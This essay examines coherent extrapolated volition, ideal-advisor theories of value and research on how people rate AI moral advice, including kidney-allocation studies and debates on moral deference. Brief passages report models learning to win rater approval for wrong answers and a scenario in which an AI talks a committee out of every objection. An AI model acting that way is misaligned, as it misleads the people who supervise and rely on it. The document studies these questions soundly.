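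To illustrate the third change, suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting other people. His real motive is hatred, though he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. If he hated less, his decision would horrify him, so Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition. The fourth change also requires the AI to predict how people would influence one another, since nobody forms values alone.

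Two more conditions are that the procedure should count only the desires people would want it to count, and that people should be able to replace it if they would prefer another. The procedure always starts from people as they are now. An AI can't begin by asking what a wiser Fred would want, because it first needs Fred's own judgment of what would make him wiser.

### What the AI does when people disagree

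Yudkowsky suggests three measures of how much to trust an extrapolation. Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Muddle is how much a person's wishes contradict each other; for example, she would refuse a banana if she got one but complain if she didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to her present self. At a short distance she would readily agree, at a medium distance she would need a long education first, and at a long distance she would find the result incomprehensible.

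Wishes are coherent when many people's extrapolated volitions strongly agree, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. A weak, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%, so this isn't a majority vote. Preventing something takes less agreement than bringing it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody can now understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would justify stopping people from destroying all the cheesecakes, but wouldn't justify filling their lives with cheesecake.

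Where people's extrapolated wishes diverge, the AI should keep their options open and wait for them to decide. If it can't predict humanity's wishes well enough to act at all, it should consult a programmer or shut down. Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may turn out to want nothing coherent.

He changed his mind about part of this within two days of writing it. He realized that the rules about how much agreement an action requires might make it too hard for people to replace a flawed procedure with a better one. He came to see the proposal mainly as a first step, in which the AI would work out what people would want to replace the proposal with.

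His later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, warns developers not to try this with their first very capable AI. It recommends giving that AI a limited task instead, because extrapolating everyone's wishes is open-ended and even "knowing more" is hard to define without making value judgments. In its example of partial agreement, nearly everyone might want the AI to prevent a disaster that would kill them all but still disagree about pizza toppings, so the AI should prevent the disaster and do nothing about toppings.

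In 2023 Yudkowsky added a problem that Thomas Cederborg had pointed out in one method of combining people's wishes. In this method, people negotiate knowing that if they fail to agree, a random person will get complete control. Suppose 99% of people would create a heaven worth +1 to everyone, and 1% would create a hell worth −100 to everyone else. For the majority, failing to agree is then worth

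0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01,

which is worse than having no future at all. The 1% could therefore demand almost everything in return for giving up their chance of control. Yudkowsky took this as a decisive reason not to use the method. He added that people of present intelligence probably shouldn't try to implement coherent extrapolated volition anyway, even if they had a long time to think about it.

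### Ideal advisors and ideal conditions

Philosophers had already used hypothetical choices to define what is good. Norlin (1995) summarizes the full-information account as saying that a person's good is roughly what she would want for herself if she fully understood, both intellectually and in imagination, her situation and the lives open to her.

*Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) discusses Peter Railton's more exact version. In it, a person's good is what he would want himself to want, or to pursue, if he considered his present situation with full and vivid information about himself and his circumstances, and made no errors in reasoning about facts or about means to his ends. The informed self therefore acts as an advisor to the actual self. A fully informed Ruth would not need a guidebook, because she would know everything in it, but she would want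 the actual Ruth to buy one.

In "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989), David Lewis defined a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions, by which he meant the fullest possible acquaintance with it in imagination. He held that to value a thing is to want to want it, so a smoker who craves cigarettes but wishes she didn't does not value them. If people would still value different things under ideal conditions, what counts as a value depends on who "we" are.

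| | Whose attitudes count | Under what conditions | What they determine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railton | One person's | Full, vivid information and no errors in reasoning | What is good for that person |
| Lewis | "Ours" | Fullest acquaintance in imagination | What is a value |
| Yudkowsky | Those of all living people | More knowledge, thought, self-improvement and growing up together | What a very capable AI should do |

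In 2004 Yudkowsky did not claim that the AI's result would have moral authority, and he wrote that someone who disagreed with it would not be obliged to change her mind. All three proposals base their standard on human attitudes and leave aside any moral truth that might hold independently of those attitudes.

### How people can be both the standard and weak supervisors

According to Loeb (1995), full-information theories combine the intuition that a person's good depends on what motivates her with the intuition that her motivations improve when she is better informed. The first intuition preserves people's constitutive authority but moves it to their informed selves, and the second allows their present answers to be wrong.

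If the standard is what Ruth would want if she knew the relevant facts, her saying "the beach" before she hears about the building site is only evidence of what she would want. An AI that knows about the site may judge that evidence better than she does. Her attitudes would still determine the correct answer, but she could get it wrong and so be a weak supervisor. The argument that nobody can be a weak supervisor about their own wants therefore works only if the standard is their present attitudes.

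Suppose Ruth makes 100 choices, and in 20 of them one missing fact would change her mind. The other 80 match her informed preferences. An AI choosing for her that knows all the facts but misjudges her reaction to them in 10 cases would match those preferences 90 times. If it told her the facts instead, all 100 of her own choices would match. As in the off-switch game, knowing more gives an AI no reason to bypass her if it can pass the facts on, which it usually can when the extrapolation is short.

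Longer extrapolations don't allow this, because nobody can give Ruth fifty years of education before she books a hotel. They are also much harder to check. Researchers could score the medical predictors against people's actual answers, but nobody has recorded what people want after fifty more years of thought. A developer could test an AI by having it predict how people's answers would change after a week of reading, and then having them do the reading. Success would be encouraging, but might not carry over to predictions about decades of thought.

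Yudkowsky thinks people should extrapolate each other's wishes only a short way. In his view, a friend who says "I've heard the argument and I still disagree" has settled the matter, because people predict each other badly and are too fond of interfering for someone else's good. He would let a very capable AI extrapolate further, though people would then have to rely on its judgment.

### Whether one person can compare every life

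In 1994 David Sobel argued that nobody could have the information these theories require. Suppose Ruth's advisor must compare the life of a woman who has never left her valley with the life of a traveling musician. To know what the first life is like, the advisor must experience it as someone who has seen nothing else, which she can't do if she has already been the musician. If she forgets the musician's life first, she can appreciate the valley but has nothing to compare it with. Her memories could all come back at the end, but she would then be judging the valley as someone who knows the world outside it. Sobel concludes that the limitations these theories remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" (quoted in Murphy 1999).

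Rosati (1995) also doubts that one person could take an unlimited "bird's-eye perspective" on all her possible lives. Each life would give her a different character, and that character would affect how she sees the other lives. Rosati adds that the advisor's wishes may have no authority over the actual person. Ruth might want to become braver, and an account that identifies her with her present motives leaves no proper place for the question of whether she should.

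Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that personal ideals are among a person's motives. An advisor who starts from everything that motivates Ruth therefore also starts from her wish to be braver.

The best answer to Sobel is to require less information, which Murphy suggests might let a theory escape the objection. To choose between two medical treatments, Ruth needs a good idea of life with the side effect, but she doesn't need to know what every possible life is like. Even two lives can be hard to compare, as the disagreement between current and former colostomy patients showed. If no comparison is possible, Yudkowsky's AI could treat the case as spread and leave the choice to her. The modest requirement may be enough for Ruth's treatment, but it helps much less with a question such as how humanity should live in a thousand years.

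### Why informed attitudes should count for more

David Enoch's "Why Idealize?" (2005) asks what justifies relying on informed attitudes, as these theories do, rather than actual ones. People charge a watch's battery so that it shows the correct time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, charging the battery wouldn't make it more accurate. Enoch argues that the same goes for value. If nothing is valuable independently of Ruth's attitudes, there is no independent value for her informed attitudes to track more accurately, so it is unclear why they should replace her current ones.

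Sobel replies that information helps an attitude reach its real object. When Ruth says "the beach", her attitude is toward the quiet beach she has in mind. Telling her about the building site lets her respond to the holiday she would actually get. This gives a reason to inform her without assuming that one holiday is better independently of what she wants. Enoch responded in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that a theory on which attitudes determine a person's good requires idealized attitudes, but not in the way most of its supporters think.

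Sobel's reply seems right when someone is missing facts, but it doesn't clearly justify removing Fred's hatred, since Fred may already know exactly who Steve is and what killing him would involve. Yudkowsky justifies removing it on the grounds that Fred wishes he didn't hate. But this sets one of Fred's desires against another, so the justification also requires a reason why his wish about what kind of person to be should take priority.

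### Many ways to idealize a person

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who is sympathetic to such theories, argued in 2021 that many procedures could turn a person's jumble of motives into settled values, and that there is no fact about which procedure is right. He considers a novel that has no falsehoods or logical errors but reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who hears about the novel would call it brainwashing, but after reading it she would say it had opened her eyes. Full information seems to require reading it, but there is no independent truth about value by which to judge which verdict is correct.

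Her present attitudes can't reliably settle which procedure to trust, because she may be undecided or mistaken about that. Appealing to the attitudes she would have under ideal conditions is circular, like telling a group that can't agree on a voting system to choose one by using the best voting system. Her approval of a procedure after going through it isn't enough either, since successful brainwashing would also leave her approving of it.

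The most promising reply is that reasonable procedures may agree on many questions. Carlsmith thinks hardly any plausible idealized version of himself would devote its life to eating bricks. An AI could try many procedures and act only where their results agreed. This would apply Yudkowsky's test of coherence within a single person.

Arbital gives a smaller example of this approach, in which someone prefers onions to pineapple on her pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. An AI could predict what she would ask for if it explained to her that these preferences are circular. If her answer would vary wildly depending on how the AI explained this, the AI could let her pick the topping and just make sure that the pizza isn't poisonous.

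Somebody still has to decide which procedures are reasonable enough to include. But including too many mostly makes the AI do less, because fewer of their results will agree. That mistake is easier to correct than following a single bad procedure.

### The same two facts in a different order

Suppose Ruth is deciding whether to move from the city to a village. She cares about rest and company, and at first gives each a weight of 0.5. She then learns that people who move to the village sleep an hour longer and see their old friends half as often, so she rates the village 8 for rest and 4 for company, and the city 4 for rest and 8 for company.

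The facts also affect what she cares about. Hearing about the sleep makes her realize how tired she is, and hearing about the friends makes her realize how much she would miss them. Suppose each fact shifts 0.2 of weight to the concern it relates to from the other, but only if the related concern already matters to her at least as much as the other when she hears the fact. Otherwise she understands the fact but her priorities stay the same.

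If she hears about sleep first, the weight of rest rises to 0.7. Company now has a weight of only 0.3, so the fact about her friends doesn't change her priorities. The village is worth 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.8 to her, and the city is worth 5.2.

| What Ruth hears | Weight of rest | Weight of company | Village | City |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep, then friends | 0.7 | 0.3 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Friends, then sleep | 0.3 | 0.7 | 5.2 | 6.8 |
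| Both at once | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

In every row she knows the same facts and has made no logical errors. Repeating the facts one at a time wouldn't change her mind in the first two rows, so her preference there is settled. The order of the facts matters because the first one changes how she responds to the second. If each fact always moved the weights by 0.2, the two changes would cancel in either order.

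The numbers are invented, but real values often form in a similar way. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a person meets someone who loves the Stoics, moves to another state with her, reads Seneca and starts spending time with libertarians. If he had met someone else first, he might have come to care about different things.

An AI that chose the order in which Ruth learned the facts would decide where she lives, even if everything it told her was true. Its developer would have the same influence if it fixed the order in advance. Yudkowsky accepts that the starting procedure programmers choose could greatly affect humanity's future, however fair they try to be. A random order would prevent anyone from steering Ruth, but chance would then decide where she lives. Ruth could be shown two facts at once, but not thousands, and even ten facts can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways.

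Ruth could choose the order herself, but she wouldn't know what difference her choice made unless the AI told her the result of each order. The AI could instead try a large sample of orders and rely on the results that rarely changed. If the results split, as they do here, it could tell her that she might come to prefer either home and explain why.

### Endorsement at each step

A developer might also require that an extrapolation continue only while the person approves of each step. This fits an intuition that *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes, that the goals by which we judge someone's life must not be completely alien to her own. The requirement would help in the case of the novel, since an altruist who learned how it affects readers could refuse to read it.

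The test wouldn't help Ruth choose between the village and the city. She would gladly hear either fact at the start and approve afterwards of what she had learned, so both orders pass. Small changes can also add up to one she would have refused if it had come all at once. If she accepts any change of up to 0.05 in her priorities, eight steps can reduce the weight she gives to company from 0.5 to 0.1. The committee in Kokotajlo's scenario also approved each step, after the AI had talked it out of every objection.

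Her original self could have a veto over the final result, but this would block improvements as well as drift. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the year 2000. He thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have come to doubt abolition if it led there. He still considered appointing a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.

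The role endorsement gives actual people depends on whose approval the AI needs. If it only has to predict that a better-informed Ruth would approve, it can complete the whole extrapolation without speaking to her. If the actual Ruth has to approve, the AI can extrapolate only as fast as she can learn, and it would have to give up most long extrapolations. But she could catch some of its wrong predictions early, and she would keep her right to decide. Yudkowsky has reason to value that right. He wrote in *What I Think, If Not Why* that his most painful memories are of people who thought they knew better and acted on his behalf.

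The actual Ruth matters most where the orders lead to different results. If nearly all of them led to the village, her answer would be evidence of a preference that the AI might predict better than she could. When they split, she has no single informed preference to predict, so her choice determines which home she wants, and her present self regains constitutive authority. The AI would still have to describe the two possibilities to her, and its description could influence her, but she would know the decision was still open.

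## AI moral advice and whether morality is a matter of what people want

Whether Ruth moves to the village is largely her own business, but her sister has a stake in whether Ruth owes her an apology, and Ruth can't make an answer to that question right by preferring it. People already ask AI systems moral questions like this, and in experiments they tend to like the replies.

### How people rate AI moral advice

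Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) compared advice from GPT-4o with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' moral questions in The Ethicist, a New York Times column. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance. In another study by the same team, people rated a GPT model's moral explanations slightly above those of ordinary participants.

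These ratings measure approval, since someone who rates an answer as "morally correct" reports that she agrees with it. The researchers had no other standard by which an answer could be wrong, so the study can't show that GPT-4o is more accurate than people about morality. According to Scientific American, a preprint of the paper nevertheless stated that language models had "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning". The published title, *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, makes a more limited claim.

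Approval might still be some evidence of quality, since a student can often follow a proof that she couldn't have found herself. But Wen and colleagues found that models can learn to win approval for wrong answers. They could detect this because they had an answer key, which doesn't exist for the moral questions in The Ethicist.

Raters may also be responding to style. In Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues' *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), 299 American adults who didn't know the source of each answer rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above people's on almost every dimension. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published response, attributes the result to GPT-4's writing style and notes that the human answers came from undergraduates.

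Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, reduced this problem by giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate. They also used 20 columns that the Times published after the model's release, whereas GPT-4o may have seen some of Dillion's columns in training. Their raters were 100 online participants, 69 business students and 17 of the 18 academics and clergy on a panel of ethics experts. When people rated single pieces of advice for usefulness, the ratings for GPT-4 and Appiah did not differ significantly. In direct comparisons, people chose GPT-4's advice 57% of the time. The ethics experts chose it 55.5% of the time, but there were too few of them to rule out chance.

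In a second experiment with 642 people, Meincke and colleagues asked some participants, before they had seen any advice, whether they would want it from a human expert or an AI. They chose the human 72.6% of the time. Others read both pieces of advice with the sources labeled and judged Appiah's more useful 53.2% of the time. Without the labels, the figure was 46.3%. Part of the drop from 72.6% to 53.2% may come from the change of question, because a person can find an AI's reply more useful and still want to hear from a human.

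### Who should get the kidney

Researchers can also score a model's moral choices by comparing them with people's. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave nine models from 2024 and 2025 a series of scenarios and asked which of two patients should get the only available kidney. They took the scenarios and the human answers from earlier studies, whose participants came mostly from rich Western countries.

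In one set of 14 scenarios, the patients differed in age, how much they drank before their diagnosis, and how many family members depended on them. Like most people, the models favored younger patients and lighter drinkers. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to choose the patient with fewer dependents. GPT-4o chose the patient with more dependents when nothing else differed, but its choices departed from the human majority's when age or drinking differed too.

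In another set, 289 people compared patients who were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily, and were healthy or in remission from skin cancer. People generally gave age more weight than drinking, but many models did the reverse. Some models also applied a single priority without exception. The two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, whereas people sometimes chose the older one if the younger drank heavily and had had skin cancer.

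The models differed most from people on scenarios that earlier researchers had designed to divide people, where most models often chose the patient the majority had rejected. Where more than 90% of people agreed, the models agreed with them. On the divisive scenarios, most models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add and the hours a patient could work afterwards, and less to obesity and time spent waiting.

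The models' answers also varied much less than people's. About 17% of people's answers in the first set went against the human majority, but only 0.2% to 6.2% of a model's answers went against that model's own usual choice. When Dickerson and colleagues added the option of flipping a coin, people used it across most scenarios, but the models rarely did. Replacing the coin flip with "I need more information" or "Both patients deserve the kidney" made little difference for most models.

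Fine-tuning on 3,960 choices by 132 people brought the models closer to human answers. The best model, with 14 billion parameters, predicted 58% of these people's other choices before fine-tuning and 77% after, about as well as a simple decision tree trained on the same data. The fine-tuned models also began to flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

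### Whether a different answer is a mistake

A gap between a model and the public is clearly an error if the model's job was to predict the public. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a test of this kind, in which two older OpenAI models differed clearly from the average ratings of 940 people in 52 of 60 situations. But Dickerson's team asked models to choose a patient, and notes that such decisions often have no single objectively correct answer. Someone who thinks kidneys should go to the patients who would gain the most years of life could say that the majority was mistaken.

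Even the models' uniformity is a fault only by some standards. Suppose 83% of people would choose patient A. A model that always chooses A will agree with a randomly selected person 83% of the time. A model that chooses A in 83% of its runs, and so reproduces the public's disagreement, will agree with her only

0.83 × 0.83 + 0.17 × 0.17 = 0.72,

or 72% of the time. A hospital might want the uniform model, because patients in the same position would get the same answer. If a transplant committee wants to know how contested a case is, it needs the percentages, which the uniform model hides.

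Some of the models' answers do look like mistakes by any standard. Listing patient B before patient A changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's preferred patient in 36% of the scenarios and GPT-4o's in 7%, though it never changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The order of the descriptions can't affect who deserves a kidney. Using the order to break a tie could be harmless, but if the patients were tied, the model should have chosen to flip the coin.

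People's answers may also rest on factual mistakes. An AI that knew the survival rates could correct someone who rejects the heavier drinker because she expects his transplant to fail, but not someone who thinks people who drink deserve less help.

### What could make a moral judgment correct

Proposals for artificial moral experts assume that moral expertise is possible. *Limitations of Computational Morality* argues that this assumption needs examining within metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether anything makes them true. Three families of metaethical views have different consequences for training an AI on people's moral labels.

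If moral realists are right that moral truths don't depend on anyone's attitudes, Ruth can be wrong about the rent cap even after she knows all the economics, and so can everyone else in her city. People can then be weak supervisors of moral judgments, as they are of proofs, and a model that departs from their labels might be more accurate than the labels.

Moral realism gives a developer a reason to want weak-to-strong generalization on moral questions but no way to measure it, because calculating how much of the performance gap the student model has recovered requires the correct answers. Williamson (2022), in *Unexceptional Moral Knowledge*, argues that if there are moral truths, people know some of them. A developer could therefore test a model on clear cases, such as whether to ruin a suit to save a drowning child. But a human simulator, which only predicts people's verdicts, would also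 pass this test.

On other views, moral truths depend on human attitudes. If they depend on the attitudes people now hold, a model trained on moral labels should predict those attitudes, and the developer only needs to correct for misclicks and unrepresentative raters. If they depend on the attitudes people would hold after learning and reflecting, as in the ideal-advisor theories, people's current labels can be wrong and an AI might predict the better answer. Either way, the developer has to decide whose attitudes to include.

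Expressivists hold that moral claims express attitudes and don't describe anything. When Ruth calls the rent cap unjust, she is opposing it, not reporting that she opposes it. On the simplest version, emotivism, her label can no more be accurate or inaccurate than a boo can. A developer who trains a model on such labels gives it a set of attitudes, and the question is which attitudes it should have. More sophisticated expressivists leave room for moral disagreement and even for learning from others. *In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) quotes Allan Gibbard, who thinks that another person's independent acceptance of a norm can count in favor of accepting it oneself.

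| What moral judgments depend on | Can people as a group be weak supervisors? | What training on their labels does |
|---|---|---|
| Truths independent of attitudes | Yes | Supplies fallible evidence of the truth |
| People's present attitudes | No, apart from slips in labeling | Teaches the model the standard itself |
| People's attitudes after reflection | Yes | Supplies a starting point for predicting the standard |
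| Nothing, because they express attitudes | The question may not apply | Gives the model the labelers' attitudes |

Suppose a developer's only moral labels came from a society in which nearly everyone approved of slavery. A realist can say that the labels are false. Someone who thinks morality depends on what people would want after reflection can say that those people would have changed their minds had they understood more. An expressivist can condemn slavery and refuse to give a model those attitudes. But someone who takes a society's present attitudes as the standard has to say that the labels were correct for that society, which is a strong reason to doubt that view. The example also counts against treating today's raters as infallible about morality.

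Even if realism is true, an accurate AI might not settle what to do. In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) objects to Williamson's realism by arguing that a person could know the normative facts and still face the question of how to act. If Ruth learned from a perfectly reliable AI that the rent cap was unjust, she would still have to decide how to vote.

### The case against deferring on moral questions

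Many philosophers think there would be something odd about Ruth simply accepting the AI's moral verdicts, even if it were more reliable than she is about morality. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, discusses someone who wonders whether it is wrong to eat meat, asks a friend, and believes the answer without hearing any reasons. Nobody objects if that person relies on the friend to learn whether animals suffer, but she seems to have a duty to make up her own mind about the moral question.

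Hills explains this by distinguishing moral knowledge from moral understanding, which consists of several abilities. Someone who understands why eating meat is wrong can follow an explanation of it and give one in her own words. She can draw the conclusion from the reasons, supply the reasons when given the conclusion, and do both in similar cases. These abilities take practice, and being told the answer doesn't provide them.

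Understanding helps a person judge new cases, and Hills thinks acting well also requires it. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone told him to does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right, so Hills says the action lacks moral worth.

Sarah McGrath thinks the oddness of moral deference poses a puzzle for moral realism. If there are deep moral facts that are hard to discover, some people should be better at discovering them, and deferring to those people should seem no odder than deferring to a geographer. Emotivism and relativism appear to avoid the puzzle because they deny such facts. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* replies that many non-realist views face it too, and Sliwa makes the same point about sophisticated expressivism. The oddness of deference is therefore weak evidence about which view of morality is right.

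McGrath's explanation is close to Hills's. In the abstract of an August 2026 talk, *Skepticism about Pure Moral Deference*, she argues that a person who defers cannot do the right thing for the reasons that make it right, and she applies this argument to artificial moral advisers.

### Replies in defense of deference

Sliwa thinks philosophers have been misled by strange examples of people asking for moral advice. A man who phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his suit to save a drowning child is disturbing because he doesn't already know the answer. Given that he doesn't, asking is the best thing he can do. In ordinary life, a couple might ask a friend whether it would be fair to request more wedding money from the richer set of parents, because they have a stake in the answer and don't trust themselves to be impartial. Some people are also better at noticing unfairness, just as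 experienced doctors are better at reading X-rays, and relying on their judgment can be a way of learning.

Hills partly agrees, writing that people with poor moral judgment may do better to follow someone else's, so trusting moral testimony is usually less than ideal but not always unacceptable. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) adds that even if testimony provides only knowledge, a person would not necessarily understand more by ignoring it.

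These replies are most persuasive when someone else will suffer from the mistake. If Ruth sat on a transplant committee and knew that an AI judged such cases better than she did, she couldn't reasonably let the wrong patient die so that her vote had more moral worth. She could keep working on her understanding after the kidney had gone to the right person. Understanding matters more in her quarrel with her sister, because an apology may not be worth much if the person making it doesn't see what she did wrong.

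AI advice also usually comes with reasons. GPT-4 gave reasons in the Ethicist experiments, and Ruth could examine and reject them. But reasons can produce agreement without understanding, and people conformed more to moral answers attributed to an AI when the answers came with explanations. A developer could use Hills's list to test for understanding by letting people discuss one dilemma with an AI and then giving them a similar one to handle alone. If they could explain their new answer and change it when a relevant detail changed, they would have learned more than the AI's verdict on the first dilemma.

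### When it is rational to defer to an AI

Apart from these moral concerns, Ruth needs to know how much weight to give the AI's opinion. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers the view that a reliable AI's answer should replace the user's own reasons. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, Ruth is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the AI is right is

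(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.79,

so if she always trusted herself in such cases, she would usually be wrong.

Lange rejects letting an AI's answer fully replace users' own reasons, because users may overlook the AI's errors and lose the ability to notice them. He thinks they should treat the answer as a weighty reason alongside their own. In his view, they should defer by default, but not when the question lies outside the area in which the AI has proved reliable, when there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, when a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or when the user has a relevant reason that the AI probably missed.

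His examples come from medicine and finance, where outcomes eventually show who was right. On contested moral questions, nobody can arrive at a figure like the 90% in the calculation without first assuming which answers are correct. The first condition would therefore usually rule out deferring for Ruth, and the third often would too, because thoughtful people disagree. She could still defer to the AI on the facts her moral judgment depends on. The fourth condition also applies to her sister, because Ruth may remember a promise she never mentioned to the AI.

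### Advisers with the right decision or the right reasons

A user may accept an AI's recommendation but reject its reasons, or share its reasons but reject the recommendation. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, November 2026) tested which of the two cases people prefer. The researchers used a questionnaire to measure the values of 121 people in the United States and Britain, and showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children.

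Three AI advisers answered each dilemma. In one, a parent who cared most about the people close to her had to choose between a promotion and family time. One adviser recommended keeping the family time because being present is how she cares for her children. Another also recommended keeping it, but because refusing the promotion now would leave her free for a bigger offer later. The third recommended the promotion because the money would help her care for her children.

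In 40% of cases, participants said they would consult the adviser that shared their values but recommended the opposite of their favored decision. They chose the adviser that matched both their values and their favored decision 31% of the time, and the one that matched only the decision 29% of the time. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want to hear an alternative argued from values they hold. But the researchers inferred each person's favored decision from the questionnaire and didn't ask what the person would do, so some participants may have picked the supposedly opposing adviser because they agreed with it.

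The preference for that adviser faded when participants considered new tasks, such as answering a hostile comment or screening job candidates, without seeing what the advisers would say. Participants also became more likely to reject all the advisers as the advisers gained control, refusing 12% of the time when they would only consult one and 38% of the time when it would act for them on the same tasks. The choices were hypothetical, so people might delegate more readily when doing so saved them real work.

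These participants wanted advice more often than they wanted to hand over the decision, which is roughly what Hills recommends. The experiment also shows a weakness in moral labels that record only a verdict. The two advisers who favored family time would get the same label, although one of them would recommend the promotion as soon as it became the better career move.

### When people disagree about what they owe each other

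Training on moral labels gets harder when the labelers disagree. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early system that learned from one medical ethicist's judgments and tried to predict her advice in new cases. The system couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, and medical ethicists disagree about cases, principles and whole ethical frameworks.

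A modern model can learn the opinions of thousands of people, but those opinions may still not produce an answer. Suppose three committee members rank three patients who need a kidney. One ranks them A, B, C; another B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so whichever patient gets the kidney, a majority would rather have given it to someone else. An AI that predicted every ranking perfectly would still need a rule for combining them, and choosing the rule is another value judgment.

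The patients' own wishes don't settle the matter either. Each has constitutive authority about wanting the kidney, and it may be clear that all three want to live, but what each is owed depends on the claims of the other two. Ruth's authority over her own wants has the same limit. She can settle whether she wants a lower rent, but her wanting it doesn't settle how much her landlord and the family looking for a flat, who have wants of their own, should give up for her.

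Voters can have the right to decide on the rent cap even if an AI understands justice better than they do. If they vote to keep the cap, the city may enforce it, but the vote doesn't make the cap just. The family still without a flat may be owed something the majority didn't want to give.
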